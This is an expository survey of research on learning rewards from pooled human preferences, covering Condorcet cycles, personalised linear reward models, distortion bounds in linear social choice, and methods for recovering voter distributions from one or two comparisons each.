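More features let a reward distinguish between responses in more ways, such as by how well each suits its prompt. But in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, Dong, Yu and Poupart argue that finer features can also expose disagreements that no single reward can fit.

### Three responses and two binary features

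Their example has one prompt and three responses, a at (1, 0), b at (0, 1) and c at (1, 1). Response a beats b, b beats c, and c beats a, each with two thirds of the votes, so the majorities form a Condorcet cycle.

If the embedding has only the first feature, a and c both have the value 1, so every reward gives them the same score and predicts an even split, although c wins two thirds of the votes. With both features, each response can have its own score, but the votes form a cycle, so no reward can match all three win rates. Under Bradley–Terry, a win rate of two thirds requires a reward gap of ln 2, or about 0.69. The gaps from a to b, b to c and c back to a would have to add up to about 2.08, but the gaps around any loop add up to zero.

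Dong and colleagues measure both problems by the excess loss, which is the Bradley–Terry loss of a reward minus the loss of a predictor that knows every true win rate. If the true rate is p and the reward predicts q, the excess loss on that pair is

KL(p, q) = p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Write p_φ for the average win rate over all the pairs that the embedding cannot tell apart from this one. Then, for any reward computed from the embedding,

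excess loss = average of KL(p, p_φ) + average of KL(p_φ, q)

The first average is the embedding loss, which comes from merging responses that voters distinguish. The second is the agreement cost, which comes from fitting one reward to the win rates that remain. The split is exact because a reward has to predict the same q for every pair in a merged group and the Bradley–Terry loss is linear in p. The group's average loss therefore depends only on q and the average win rate p_φ.

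The table gives both parts for the best possible reward in the example, averaged over two independent random draws from the three responses. The last column is a lower bound on the total.

| Embedding | Embedding loss | Agreement cost | Total | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First feature only | 0.038 | 0 | 0.038 | 0.037 |
| Both features | 0 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.012 |

In both cases, the best reward ties all three responses. The second feature turns embedding loss into agreement cost and leaves the total unchanged.

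### A lower bound and its limits

The bound in the last column comes from Theorem 4.1 of Dong and colleagues:

excess loss ≥ 2e + (ℓ²/2) · P

Here e is the mean squared difference between p and p_φ, and P is the probability that three randomly drawn responses form a cycle in which every majority, measured by p_φ, is at least 1/2 + δ. Each cycle has a weight of at most 1/4, and the weight is lower when its majorities are lopsided. The margin δ can be chosen freely, and ℓ = ln((1 + 2δ)/(1 − 2δ)) is the corresponding reward gap. Around such a cycle, the gaps that would match the votes add up to at least 3ℓ, but the actual gaps add up to zero, so the reward must be wrong by at least ℓ per pair on average. The theorem covers rewards whose predicted votes are never more lopsided than p_φ.

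To compare embeddings of different sizes, Dong and colleagues assume that they are nested: if two responses look identical with d + 1 features, they also look identical with d. This holds whenever a developer adds features to an existing list, but it need not hold between two separately trained encoders. Under this assumption, e never rises as d grows. For the cycles, they prove that

P ≥ P* − 3e/δ²

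where P* is a fixed number that reflects how often the true win rates form cycles with a margin of 2δ. As e falls, the right-hand side rises. This is the sense in which finer features reduce one part of the loss and raise the other.

The second half of that claim is informative only if the embedding already reproduces the true win rates closely. P* is at most 1/4 and δ must be below 1/4, so the right-hand side is negative unless e is below about 0.005, which corresponds to a root-mean-square error of about 7 percentage points in the win rates.

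The agreement cost can also fall when an embedding becomes finer. Number nine responses from 1 to 9 and suppose that every voter almost always prefers the higher number. A coarse embedding merges 2, 4 and 9 into one group, 1, 6 and 8 into another, and 3, 5 and 7 into a third. The group with 9 beats the group with 8, the group with 8 beats the group with 7, and the group with 7 beats the group with 9, each in five of the nine comparisons between the two groups. The coarse embedding creates a cycle even though the voters all agree, and separating the nine responses removes it.

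Adding features to a list also cannot raise the best achievable total. Any reward that uses the shorter list is still available with the longer one, because it can ignore the new features. A linear reward can do this by giving them zero weight. With unlimited data and a complete fit, a developer therefore loses nothing by adding features.

The linear model also divides the loss differently. Ge and colleagues assume that no two candidates have the same feature vector, so no candidates are merged and the embedding loss is zero. Having too few features still limits which rankings are feasible (a candidate at the centre of a triangle formed by three others can never come first), but the resulting loss is counted in the agreement cost.

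### Jokes, sushi and dialogues

Dong and colleagues tested the trade-off on one synthetic and three real data sets. The synthetic voters were of several types, and their preferences combined a shared ranking, a cyclic part that differed by type, and noise. The real data sets were Jester (people's ratings of jokes), Sushi (rankings of kinds of sushi) and MT-Bench (human judgements of responses in multi-turn dialogues). They embedded the real items using two pretrained sentence encoders.

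In the synthetic tests, a random projection turned each item into a string of binary digits, and the embedding of dimension d kept the first d digits. Items with the same digits formed a group. Gradient descent then fitted one score per group with the Bradley–Terry loss. Using binary digits matters because ordinary real-valued features almost never give two texts the same vector, so even one such feature would leave each text in its own group.

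As the dimension d grew, the embedding loss fell and the agreement cost rose. Their sum was often lowest at an intermediate dimension on the synthetic, Jester and Sushi data. For MT-Bench, Dong and colleagues say only that this "may be" the case. They plot these minima but do not give the dimensions as numbers.

An intermediate minimum is puzzling for a fitted reward, because the groups are nested and each has a free score, so the lowest possible total loss cannot rise with d. If the codes for the real data were built the same way, the upturn probably comes from gradient descent stopping short of the optimum, or from error in the estimated losses.

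The experiments also covered direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. The reward for each response is implicit in how much training changed that response's probability. A rising total is easier to explain here because the researchers kept the trained model fixed and averaged its implicit rewards within each group, so nothing adapted to the finer groups.

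Developers have limited data, which gives them a reason to avoid unnecessary capacity, because it can lead to overfitting. Overfitting can occur without any Condorcet cycle.

### When the reward changes the responses

Training the embedding and the reward together might find the right level of detail automatically. Dong and colleagues study a loop that fits the reward to the current responses, shifts probability towards high-reward responses as in the idealised training described earlier, and then refits the reward.

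They prove that, with the embedding held fixed, one such step changes e by exactly the covariance between a pair's squared error, (p − p_φ)², and the factor by which the step changes the pair's probability. The error therefore grows if the reward favours responses that the embedding describes badly. A similar covariance gives the change in how often three random responses form a cycle. Fitting the reward does not control the sign of either covariance, so neither the error nor the frequency of cycles has to fall.

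The loop can settle only when every response that still occurs has the same reward, because any difference in reward would shift the probabilities again. In a ten-round synthetic run that started from a constant embedding, the embedding loss and the total excess loss both grew, while the agreement cost rose at some dimensions and fell at others.

These results depend on a loop that repeatedly shifts the responses towards high rewards. Standard RLHF also penalises the language model for moving far from its starting point, but this loop has no such penalty. If a developer trains the embedding and the head on a fixed set of comparisons, the response probabilities never change, so the propositions do not apply.

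### Cycles among linear voters

In this framework, an annotator's utility can be any function of the response, and the cycles arise when the votes are pooled. Requiring every voter to be linear does not remove them. Three linear voters without any noise produce the cycle in the example:

| Voter's θ | Reward of a | Reward of b | Reward of c | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −2) | −1 | −2 | −3 | a, b, c |
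| (−1, 2) | −1 | 2 | 1 | b, c, a |
| (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 3 | c, a, b |

With only one feature, linearity rules out cycles because voters can have only two opposite rankings, and the larger group wins every comparison. With two features, an odd number of voters can produce a cycle only if there is no direction on which they all agree, as here. With three or more features, cycles can occur even among voters who agree on some directions.

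Whether voters are linear also depends on the embedding. The three voters in the table are linear when the embedding includes both features, but not when it includes only the first, because a and c have the same value on that feature and every voter ranks one above the other. Removing a feature can therefore make a linear voter nonlinear, but adding one cannot, because the voter can give the new feature zero weight.

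Adding features can make a nonlinear voter linear. Suppose three responses are 100, 200 and 300 words long, and a voter likes the middle one best and the shortest one least. No linear reward in length alone gives this ranking. With length in hundreds of words and its square as features, the responses are at (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9), and θ = (4.4, −1) gives them rewards of 3.4, 4.8 and 4.2. But these features make all six rankings feasible, so the model also allows cycles, which length alone excluded. A cycle can occur only if at least one voter likes the middle response least.

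Cycles are a more serious limitation the more often they occur. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, when no vote is tied, some reward agrees with every majority if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. With three responses, about 6% of populations have a cycle if the shares of voters holding each of the six rankings are picked at random. If at least three voters each draw a ranking at random, the probability of having no cycle falls exponentially with the number of responses, so cycles become almost certain. The paper extends this result to populations in which some responses are more popular than others, within fixed limits.

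Their proof does not carry over directly to linear voters, because it relies on every ranking having a positive probability, and almost no ranking of a long list is feasible in a fixed embedding. With linear voters, whether a cycle appears depends on the voters' vectors. The three voters in the table also produce a cycle on any three responses close enough to a, b and c. If randomly generated responses have some chance of landing near each of those points, a long enough list will almost certainly contain a cycle. But if more than half of the voters share one vector, no list of responses contains a cycle.

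Nasipuri and colleagues keep a scalar reward by dropping some of the majority preferences in a cycle, but Liu and colleagues favour giving up scalar rewards. In Nash learning from human feedback, a method from Google DeepMind, two language models compete to produce the response that people prefer. On the three-response cycle, the equilibrium gives each response a probability of one third. The best Bradley–Terry reward ties the three, so idealised training on that reward leaves their original probabilities unchanged. A tie is defensible when voters are divided this evenly. The loss of information is more serious in a lopsided cycle, where any reward without ties must contradict at least one clear majority.

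### Fitting a vector for each person

All the results for linear voters assume that each person has a vector in one shared embedding. Researchers who personalise reward models have fitted such vectors to data, so we can examine the assumption.

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) starts from a frozen reward model that describes each response by 4,096 numbers. It learns a small set of shared linear rewards on these features and gives each person nonnegative weights that add up to 1. A person's reward is the weighted sum of the shared rewards, so it is also linear in the frozen embedding. For a new person, only the weights need fitting. *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) also represents each person by weights on shared base rewards. According to Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, that method could infer a new person's weights from as few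 as ten comparisons.

In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025) learned the features as well. They replaced the last layer of Gemma 1.1 2B, a small language model, with a layer that produces up to 128 features, and trained the model together with a weight vector for each rater. To adapt to a new person, they froze the features and fitted only that person's weights.

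The table shows how well these methods and a later one, Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD), predicted the choices of people who were not in the main training, on comparisons that were also new.

| Method and data | New voters | Answers per new voter | Accuracy with personal weights | Accuracy of one shared reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoRe, PersonalLLM | 1,000 simulated | 9 | 93.3% | 86.4% |
| LoRe, Reddit summaries | 20 people | 50 | 66.7% | 64.3% |
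| LoRe, PRISM (affected by a bug) | 643 people | about 4 | 71.0% | 61.0% |
| 32 learned features, UltraFeedback | 500 simulated | 10 | about 70% | lower |
| RBD, Community Alignment | 60 people | 50 | 66.1% | 66.6% |

We can learn little from the simulated voters about whether real people's preferences are linear, because the researchers made the voters linear. The PersonalLLM voters score a response by a weighted sum of ten existing reward models. The figures are for the most diverse of three simulated populations. Barreto and colleagues defined 13 features, such as a response's length and its number of adverbs, and each simulated voter likes or dislikes each of them. The methods did not have access to the true features or weights, so the results show that a few answers from a linear voter can be enough to estimate that voter's preferences.

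In another test, Barreto and colleagues used publicly available reward models as the voters, eight for one data set and ten for the other. They trained on all but one model and adapted to the last with 50 answers. The learned features matched or beat a single shared reward in most cases. This test is closer to real preferences because the reward models had learned from human judgements, but each model averages over many people. The researchers kept only examples on which at least three of the models disagreed with the majority, which makes personal weights more useful than they would be on ordinary data.

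### Results for real people

The strongest published result for real people was LoRe's on PRISM, a collection of conversations between language models and 1,500 participants from 75 countries. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) found an error in the released code that undermines this result. The code stored each preferred response as plain text but each rejected one as a Python list, with brackets and quotation marks, so a reward could distinguish them by punctuation alone. When they corrected the formatting, accuracy on held-out comparisons fell from about 98% to about 59%, no better than the original reward model. Private correspondence with Bose and colleagues indicated that the bug had also affected the published accuracies.

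Eldagla and colleagues then ran their own test with RBD, which splits each person's weights into a part shared by the whole population and a personal deviation. It allows negative weights, so one person can like what another dislikes. The embedding again had 4,096 frozen features from a Skywork reward model. They fitted RBD to data from 200 English-speaking participants in Community Alignment, a large preference data set, with a median of 225 comparisons each, and tried between 1 and 20 shared rewards.

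RBD predicted about 67% of held-out choices, compared with 64% for the original reward model. All of the improvement came from the shared part, since removing every personal deviation changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. The deviations did not help even for the 37 people with at least 250 comparisons. For new people, personal weights lowered accuracy by about 1.2 points when fitted to five answers and gave no benefit when fitted to 50. Personal weights also gave no reliable benefit on PRISM, which had about 15 held-out comparisons per person.

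Eldagla and colleagues tested whether the method can find personal preferences at all, since a null result like this could mean that it cannot. They altered PRISM's embeddings so that two groups of people had opposite preferences along a chosen direction. With 15 comparisons per person, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%. The method can therefore detect large linear differences between people from little data, though perhaps not small ones.

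The null result has three possible explanations. Most people's vectors may be almost the same, with much of the remaining variation due to noise. People may differ in ways that are linear in this embedding but too weak to estimate from a few hundred answers. Or their differences may not be linear in this embedding at all. A result from Barreto and colleagues makes the last explanation plausible. When they learned features without distinguishing between raters and then fitted personal weights to those features, the personal weights gave no improvement over a single shared reward. Features trained to predict pooled preferences may leave out what people disagree about, and the frozen embeddings of ordinary reward models are trained this way.

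The planted preferences cannot settle this, because they were constructed to be linear in the embedding. Having the same people judge the same pairs twice would help. If their answers were consistent but no vector in the embedding predicted them, noise could not be the explanation.

A close fit to the answers already collected would not establish linearity either, because a vector of 4,096 weights can fit almost any few hundred answers. On the corrected data, LoRe fitted 99.5% of its training comparisons but predicted only 61% of the held-out ones. It almost matched the original reward model with a single shared reward in its basis, and did worse as the basis grew. The extra capacity made its predictions worse because the data were limited, and this result does not involve cycles.

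Testing linearity also requires different data from training an accurate personalised reward model. Barreto and colleagues prove a bound on the gap between training loss and loss in the whole population. For a fixed total number of answers, the bound is smallest when as many raters as possible give one answer each. Checking whether one person's preferences are linear in the features requires many answers from that person.

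This uncertainty matters for proposals that use fitted vectors as voters. Freedman suggests a jury of personal linear rewards that each rank the candidate responses, with a voting rule picking the winner. Because the jury chooses a response directly, no single reward has to reproduce the outcome, and only the voting rule has to deal with cycles. But if personal deviations carry no reliable information, the jurors' disagreements would be mostly estimation error. Freedman's proof of concept used simulated annotators that were designed to have real differences.

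### Principles as directions

Hollender and Kraiczy use principles as the voters, which avoids some of these difficulties only if each principle corresponds to a definite direction in the embedding. Eldagla and colleagues provide some evidence on how well defined such directions are. For each of several concepts, they had a language model write pairs of responses that differed in that concept, then took the difference between the two sides' average embeddings as the concept's vector.

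The vectors changed little when they were built from different halves of the same model's examples, with an average cosine of about 0.95. (The cosine is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones.) When another model wrote the examples from the same instructions, the average cosine between the two versions of a concept was only 0.67. It was 0.95 for creativity but −0.25 for repetition, so the two repetition vectors pointed partly in opposite directions, even though both sets of examples looked correct. A developer who made "avoid repetition" a voter could get a vector that favours repetition by the other model's standard.

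Different concepts can also have nearly the same vector. The cosine between "safety" and "values" was 0.98. Two such principles would agree on almost every comparison, so counting both would give one consideration nearly twice the weight.

Even the shared direction in people's preferences is less certain than its accuracy suggests. Eldagla and colleagues split 941 Community Alignment participants into two halves and fitted a population vector to each. On held-out comparisons, the two vectors had almost the same accuracy, and their scores had a correlation of 0.92. But the cosine between the vectors was 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. If comparisons were equally likely to point in any direction in the embedding, the two vectors would disagree on about 38% of them.

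They agree on real data because real responses differ in far fewer directions than the embedding allows. PO over the embedding space treats all directions equally, so one of these vectors could satisfy it and the other fail it, even with no visible difference between them on the responses people judged. Restricting the axiom to directions that real responses can take would avoid this, but a developer would first have to identify those directions.

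## Measuring lost welfare, and learning preferences from two answers per voter

PO and PMC depend on which candidate each voter prefers, but not on how strongly. If two voters slightly prefer one response and a third strongly prefers another, PMC favors the first response. A welfare criterion instead adds up the voters' utilities, where a voter's utility for a candidate is the linear reward given by that voter's own vector. Two recent papers use welfare to choose candidates while still assuming that voters are linear, which the tests on real people leave uncertain. Choosing by welfare is difficult because voters report comparisons, not utilities.

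### How much welfare a ranking can hide

Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, ask how much welfare a rule can lose because it has only rankings to work with. Their measure, distortion, dates from 2006. For a given profile, it is the largest possible value of

(welfare of the best candidate) / (expected welfare of the rule's choice)

over all utilities that are consistent with the rankings. A distortion of 1 means that the rule always finds the best candidate, and a distortion of 5 means that it may get only a fifth of the available welfare. The distortion of a rule is its worst value over all profiles.

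Suppose there are two features, with candidate a at (1, 0), b at (0, 1) and m at (1/2, 1/2). Each voter's vector is (t, 1 − t) for some t between 0 and 1. Two of the three voters rank the candidates a, m, b, so each has a t of at least 1/2. The third ranks them b, m, a, which means t is at most 1/2 for that voter. Let T be the sum of the three values of t. From the rankings, we know only that T lies between 1 and 2.5. Candidate a has welfare T, b has 3 − T, and m always has 1.5. The worst case for each choice occurs at T = 1 or T = 2.5.

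| Choice | Welfare if T = 1 | Welfare if T = 2.5 | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 2.5 | 2 |
| b | 2 | 0.5 | 5 |
| m | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.67 |
| a with probability 8/13, otherwise b | 1.38 | 1.73 | 1.44 |

PMC requires a to come first, because the majority ranking is a, m, b and θ = (1, 0) produces it. The compromise candidate, m, has the lowest distortion of any single candidate. Choosing at random between a and b does even better in expected welfare.

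Without some limit on utilities, one voter could have an arbitrarily high utility for a candidate that everyone else ranks last, and any rule that passed over this candidate would have unbounded distortion. Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik assume that no voter or candidate vector has a negative entry, that the entries of each vector sum to 1, and that every voter's vector is a weighted average of candidates' vectors.

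These assumptions are stricter than those of the original linear model. They rule out a voter who dislikes a feature, such as the dissenter with the vector (−1, 0) in the six-candidate example, unless the developer adds an opposite feature for that voter to like. The ratio also depends on where utility is zero. Adding 10 to every voter's utility for every candidate in the table would change no ranking but would reduce a's distortion from 2 to 1.03.

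### Bounds that depend on the number of features

The new bounds depend only on d, the number of features. Bounds that weakened with every added candidate would be of little use for a language model, which can produce far more responses than its embedding has features. The table gives the new bounds up to constant factors.

| Setting | Randomised rules | Deterministic rules |
|---|---|---|
| Features known, entries sum to 1 | best possible is √d | best possible is between d² and d³ |
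| Features known, vectors of length 1 | best possible is between d^(1/4) and √d | best possible is between d^(3/2) and d² |
| Features unknown to the rule | d is achievable | no upper bound known |

The result does not depend on the number of candidates because every voter has a utility of at least 1/d for their favourite, however long the list is. A voter's vector v is a weighted average of the candidates' vectors, so the voter's average utility, with the same weights, is v · v. This is at least 1/d when the entries of v sum to 1, and the voter's utility for their favourite is at least the average. With linear utilities, adding a copy of a candidate also does not change which utilities are possible, because the copy has the same features as the original. It does change them in the older model, where each voter's utilities over the whole list must sum to 1.

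Plurality, which elects the candidate with the most first places, loses this advantage. Its distortion is of order d times the number of candidates or voters, whichever is smaller. The published proof of the lower bound contains a small error. It places the winner at the centre, (1/d, …, 1/d), and counts only two voters' utility for it, although every voter has a utility of 1/d for the centre. Moving the winner to the end of an axis repairs the proof.

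For example, suppose there are ten features, with 98 identical candidates at the end of the first axis and one candidate at the end of each other axis. Of 100 voters, 98 care only about the first feature, and each votes for a different one of the identical candidates. The other two weight all features equally and vote for the candidate on the second axis, who wins with two votes. The winner's welfare is 0.2, while any of the identical candidates would have had 98.2, so the distortion is 491.

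*Maximum coordinate plurality* avoids this by shortlisting one candidate with the highest value for each feature. It then holds a plurality vote on this shortlist of at most d candidates. Every voter puts a weight of at least 1/d on some feature, and the shortlisted candidate for that feature has a value of at least 1/d on it. Each voter's favourite on the shortlist is therefore worth at least 1/d² to them. The winner gets at least n/d votes, so its welfare is at least n/d³, and no candidate's welfare can exceed n.

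No deterministic rule can do much better. Suppose there is one candidate on each axis and the voters form d − 2 equal groups, each with its own favourite. Of the two remaining candidates, half of the groups rank a second and the other half rank b second. If the rule elects a or b, the winner may be worth nothing to anyone, because voters may care only about their favourites. If it elects one group's favourite, that group may be almost indifferent between the candidates, with utilities near 1/d, and the winner may be worth nothing to everyone else. The candidate ranked second by the other half of the groups could be worth 1/2 to each voter in that half. The distortion is then at least d(d − 2)/4, or 2,450 with 100 features.

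Randomising reduces the loss to order √d. The rule that achieves this, the linear stable lottery, combines two methods and uses each half of the time:

- The first draws a committee of about √d candidates and picks one member at random. The rule chooses the committee's distribution so that, for any outside candidate, at most n/√d voters on average prefer that candidate to the whole committee. Such a distribution exists for every profile.
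- The second ignores the votes. It picks candidates with probabilities that make the product of the entries of their average feature vector as large as possible, which gives every voter an expected utility of at least 1/d.

If some candidate has high welfare, the committee method obtains part of it, and if none does, the second method's modest guarantee is enough. The combined distortion is at most 2√d, which is 20 with 100 features and about 90 with 2,048. Even this rule may therefore obtain only about 1% of the available welfare in an embedding of realistic size.

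A rule without access to the features can keep the distortion to order d by drawing committees of 2d candidates. A random dictatorship, which elects the favourite of a randomly chosen voter, has distortion of at least order d. It does badly when each group of voters has its own favourite but everyone likes the same second choice almost as much.

A good worst-case ratio does not guarantee PO, because both new rules can elect a candidate that every voter likes less than another. Suppose all voters have the vector (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the candidates are at (0.5, 0.5, 0), (0.6, 0, 0.4), (0, 0.6, 0.4) and (0, 0, 1). Maximum coordinate plurality leaves the first candidate off its shortlist and elects the second or third, which gives every voter a utility of 0.3 instead of the 0.5 they would get from the first. The linear stable lottery can elect such a candidate because one of its two methods ignores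 the votes. With 100 candidates on 100 axes, that method picks each with equal probability, so even if all voters have the same favourite, the rule picks another candidate at least 49.5% of the time.

### The best choice for a given set of votes

Worst-case bounds come from contrived profiles, but Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik show how to compute the lowest-distortion choice for the votes actually collected. Since utilities are linear, a candidate's welfare is n times its inner product with the average of the voters' vectors. The algorithm therefore needs only the set F of average vectors consistent with the rankings. In the three-voter example, F contains the vectors (t, 1 − t) with t between 1/3 and 5/6.

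To find the best single candidate, the algorithm uses linear programs to compute the largest possible ratio of welfares over F for every pair of candidates. It then picks the candidate whose worst ratio is lowest. To find the best lottery, it starts with a few vectors from F and computes the lottery that does best against them. It then searches F for a vector on which this lottery does worse than its guarantee, adds that vector, and repeats until no such vector remains. Both versions use rankings only as lists of pairwise comparisons, so they also work when voters have answered only some of the questions.

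Choosing the single candidate with the lowest distortion never requires violating PO. If every voter prefers x to y, then x's welfare is at least as high as y's under all consistent utilities, so x's distortion is no higher. Breaking ties in favour of x is therefore enough to satisfy PO.

A developer can also use F to evaluate a response that nobody has ranked, without collecting new votes. In the example, a new candidate at (0.62, 0.38) would have a distortion of 1.45, almost as low as the best lottery's. But F describes only the voters who took part, and the paper gives no guarantee for a wider population.

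The experiments used film ratings from MovieLens, with 25 films and 100 voters in each sample, and a survey in which 100 people rated five statements about abortion. As expected, the computed optimum beat the fixed rules, and its lead seemed to grow with the number of features, d. Distortion fell as d rose, contrary to the trend in the worst-case bounds. Those bounds rely on candidates at the ends of the axes, which real embeddings need not contain. The lists were also short. Picking one of five statements at random guarantees a distortion of at most 5, whatever the embedding, so the survey could not have shown much growth with d. The film data do not test linearity, because the films' features came from fitting a linear model to the ratings.

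Voters who sometimes make mistakes reveal more about how much they care, because they make fewer mistakes when the difference matters to them. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) uses this in a setting without features, where each voter answers according to their own Bradley–Terry model. According to Halpern and colleagues' summary, distortion then depends on η, which measures how reliably voters choose the response they value more. When η is large, the response with the highest Bradley–Terry reward can have a distortion of about η or more, up to order η². No method that uses one comparison per voter can guarantee less than about η/2, which Nash learning from human feedback achieves. The guarantees weaken as voters become more reliable, because their answers then reveal less about how much they care.

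### The average voter from one comparison each

Choosing a candidate from voters' rankings can lose a lot of welfare, even when every voter ranks the complete list of candidates. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* finds the candidate with the highest welfare from a single comparison per voter, because it lets the developer ask a wider range of questions. In the three-voter example, every candidate's features sum to 1, so every comparison has the direction (1, −1), and no question can distinguish t = 0.6 from t = 1. The newer paper assumes that for every direction in the embedding, the developer can find a prompt and two responses that differ in that direction. It also allows negative entries but requires every voter's vector to have length one.

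The voters are now a random sample from a large population. A candidate's average utility in the population is its inner product with the average voter vector, written θ̄, so θ̄ is all that a welfare-maximising developer needs. To estimate it, the developer asks each sampled voter about a random direction q. If the voter prefers that direction, the developer records q, and otherwise records zero. For a voter with vector θ, the recorded directions fill the half of the sphere centred on θ. Everything at right angles to θ cancels, so their average points along θ. Its length is a known constant c, which is 1/π in two dimensions and about 1/√(2πd) in general. Averaging over voters gives

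θ̄ = (1/c) · (average of the recorded vectors)

The number of voters needed for an error of length ε grows in proportion to d/ε². With 2,048 features, a typical error of 0.1 takes about 640,000 voters. If no candidate's feature vector is longer than B, the estimate of any candidate's average utility is then off by at most εB. This bound holds even for responses and prompts that nobody has judged. It also holds for people who weren't asked, if the annotators are a random sample of the intended population. If the developer recruits a narrow group, θ̄ describes only that group.

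θ̄ is an average of the voters' vectors, so it lies in their cone and satisfies PO over the embedding space whenever there is a direction that all voters prefer. A Bradley–Terry fit gives the same direction when comparisons are evenly spread, so θ̄ fails PMC over the embedding space for the same reason.

The error bound also gives the finite-sample version of PO that Hollender and Kraiczy's theorem lacks. A unanimous preference may be violated if its margin is below ε. With 2,048 features, a voter's margin on a comparison of length one in a random direction is typically about 0.02, and reducing the error to that size takes about 13 million voters.

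*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion, showing that without further structure, nobody can learn the average reward from anonymous comparisons. Halpern and colleagues explain that two populations can produce the same win rates even though their average rewards differ. Linear utilities avoid this problem because questions in other directions reveal how each voter trades one feature against another, and the fixed length gives every voter equal weight, even those who care more about everything.

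The assumption about directions is essential. Suppose half of the voters have the vector (1, 0, 0) and half have about (0, 0.1, 0.995), but no two available responses differ in the third feature. The method would estimate the first two entries of θ̄ as (0.5, 0.5) instead of (0.5, 0.05), because yes-or-no answers don't measure how little the second group cares about anything the developer can change. It would then choose a response at (0, 1, 0) over one at (0.4, 0, 0), although the second has four times the welfare. This matters in practice because real responses differ in far fewer directions than the embedding has.

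### Indifference or an even split

Average utility can hide disagreement. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half of the annotators and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but a developer who cares about inequality would choose the first. Making that choice requires more than one comparison per annotator.

In one population in the plane, half of the voters have the vector (1, 0) and half have (−1, 0). In another, half have (0, 1) and half have (0, −1). A response at (1, 0) gives voters in the first population utilities of 1 or −1, and everyone in the second a utility of 0. Yet every comparison splits 50 to 50 in both populations, because each voter has an exact opposite who gives the other answer. These splits would not distinguish the two populations even with more voters.

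Asking each voter two questions distinguishes the two populations. If the first question has direction (1, 0.2) and the second has direction (1, −0.2), voters in the first population always give the same answer to both, and voters in the second always give different answers. The developer only needs to know which two answers came from the same person, not who that person is.

In general, two answers per voter identify the second moment of the population, a d × d table of the average product of each pair of entries of θ. From this table and θ̄, the developer can compute how much utility for any candidate varies across voters. The method is similar to the one for θ̄. If a voter says yes to both random directions, the developer records the table of products of the entries of q₁ with those of q₂, and otherwise a table of zeros. The average of these tables, divided by c², estimates the second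 moment. The same method with k answers per voter gives the k-th moment, the average of products of k entries.

*Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* proves the stronger result that two answers per voter identify the entire distribution. Only one distribution of voters can produce the observed shares of answer pairs, given unlimited voters and questions in every direction. The argument has three steps:

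1. Single answers already determine every average of an odd number of entries, such as the average of θ₁³ or of θ₁θ₂². They say nothing about averages of an even number of entries, because opposite voters cancel in the answers but not in θ₁².
2. Any product of an even number of entries splits into two odd products. For instance, θ₁²θ₂² is θ₁ times θ₁θ₂². One answer provides an estimate of the first factor, and a second answer from the same voter, to an independent question, provides an estimate of the other.
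3. The averages of all such products determine a distribution on the sphere completely.

This result is about what is possible with unlimited data. For the fourth moment, the paper's upper bound on the number of voters needed grows like d² with four answers per voter, but like d¹⁴ with two. With d = 2,048 features, d¹⁴ is more than 10⁴⁶. A better method might need far fewer voters, but nobody has shown one.

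Asking how strongly a voter prefers a response can replace the second comparison. The voter answers yes to this graded question only if the difference in utility exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and the direction is (1, 0), half of the first population says yes and nobody in the second does. For almost every threshold, one graded answer per voter is enough to identify the whole distribution. The paper gives no bound on the number of voters needed, because the estimates become unstable near certain thresholds. It also acknowledges that measuring the strength of preferences reliably is hard in practice.

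### Choosing with more than the average

With the first two moments, a developer can rank candidates by risk-adjusted welfare, which is average utility minus α times the standard deviation across voters. The guarantee is weaker than for average utility alone, because a small error in the variance can cause a much larger error in the standard deviation. With α = 1, keeping the error below a tenth of B takes about 14,000 times as many voters as for average utility, if we ignore constants in the bounds.

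Risk-adjusted welfare can also violate PO, which the paper does not discuss. Suppose a response is worth 1 to 90% of voters and 3 to the other 10%. Its average is 1.2 and its standard deviation is 0.6, so with α = 0.5 its score is 0.9. Every voter prefers it to a response worth 0.95 to everyone, but the second response wins with a score of 0.95 because the penalty for inequality outweighs the first response's higher average.

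Nash welfare, the average logarithm of utility, favours equality without this fault, because raising anyone's utility always raises the score. It requires every utility to be positive, so it cannot be used for a response that some voters would rate below zero. A limited number of moments approximates it well if utilities do not vary too widely. If the highest possible utility is nine times the lowest, the error is at most 0.17 with two moments and 0.025 with four. Neither Nash nor risk-adjusted welfare is generally a linear function of the candidate's features, so a developer who uses them gives up a linear reward, although each voter's utility is still linear.

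The distribution can also help a developer choose a committee, meaning a set of responses from which each voter takes their favourite. In the population split between (1, 0) and (−1, 0), any one response has an average utility of zero, but the pair (1, 0) and (−1, 0) gives everyone a utility of 1. The same pair gives everyone a utility of zero in the population split between (0, 1) and (0, −1), so a developer with one answer per voter could not know whether to offer it. The paper proves that moments up to order Bd/ε are enough to find a committee within ε of the best. Even with ten features, B = 1 and ε = 0.1, that means on the order of a hundred moments, so the result is far from practical use.

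### Bradley–Terry voters and a choice among three

The results so far assume that voters answer without error. The appendix of *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* extends the main results to voters whose answers follow the Bradley–Terry model. One comparison per voter still identifies θ̄ and two still identify the distribution, but noise makes the estimates much less efficient. With 2,048 features and comparisons of length one, most differences in utility are so small that voters answer almost at random. Estimating θ̄ then takes about 5,000 times as many voters as it does when they answer without error.

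The result also relies on all voters' vectors having the same length, which in a Bradley–Terry model means that all voters are equally decisive. If lengths vary, a voter with a longer vector has more influence, but not in proportion to its length. In two dimensions, a voter with a vector of length 10 has about 2.7 times the influence of a voter with a vector of length 1, but ten times the weight in true welfare.

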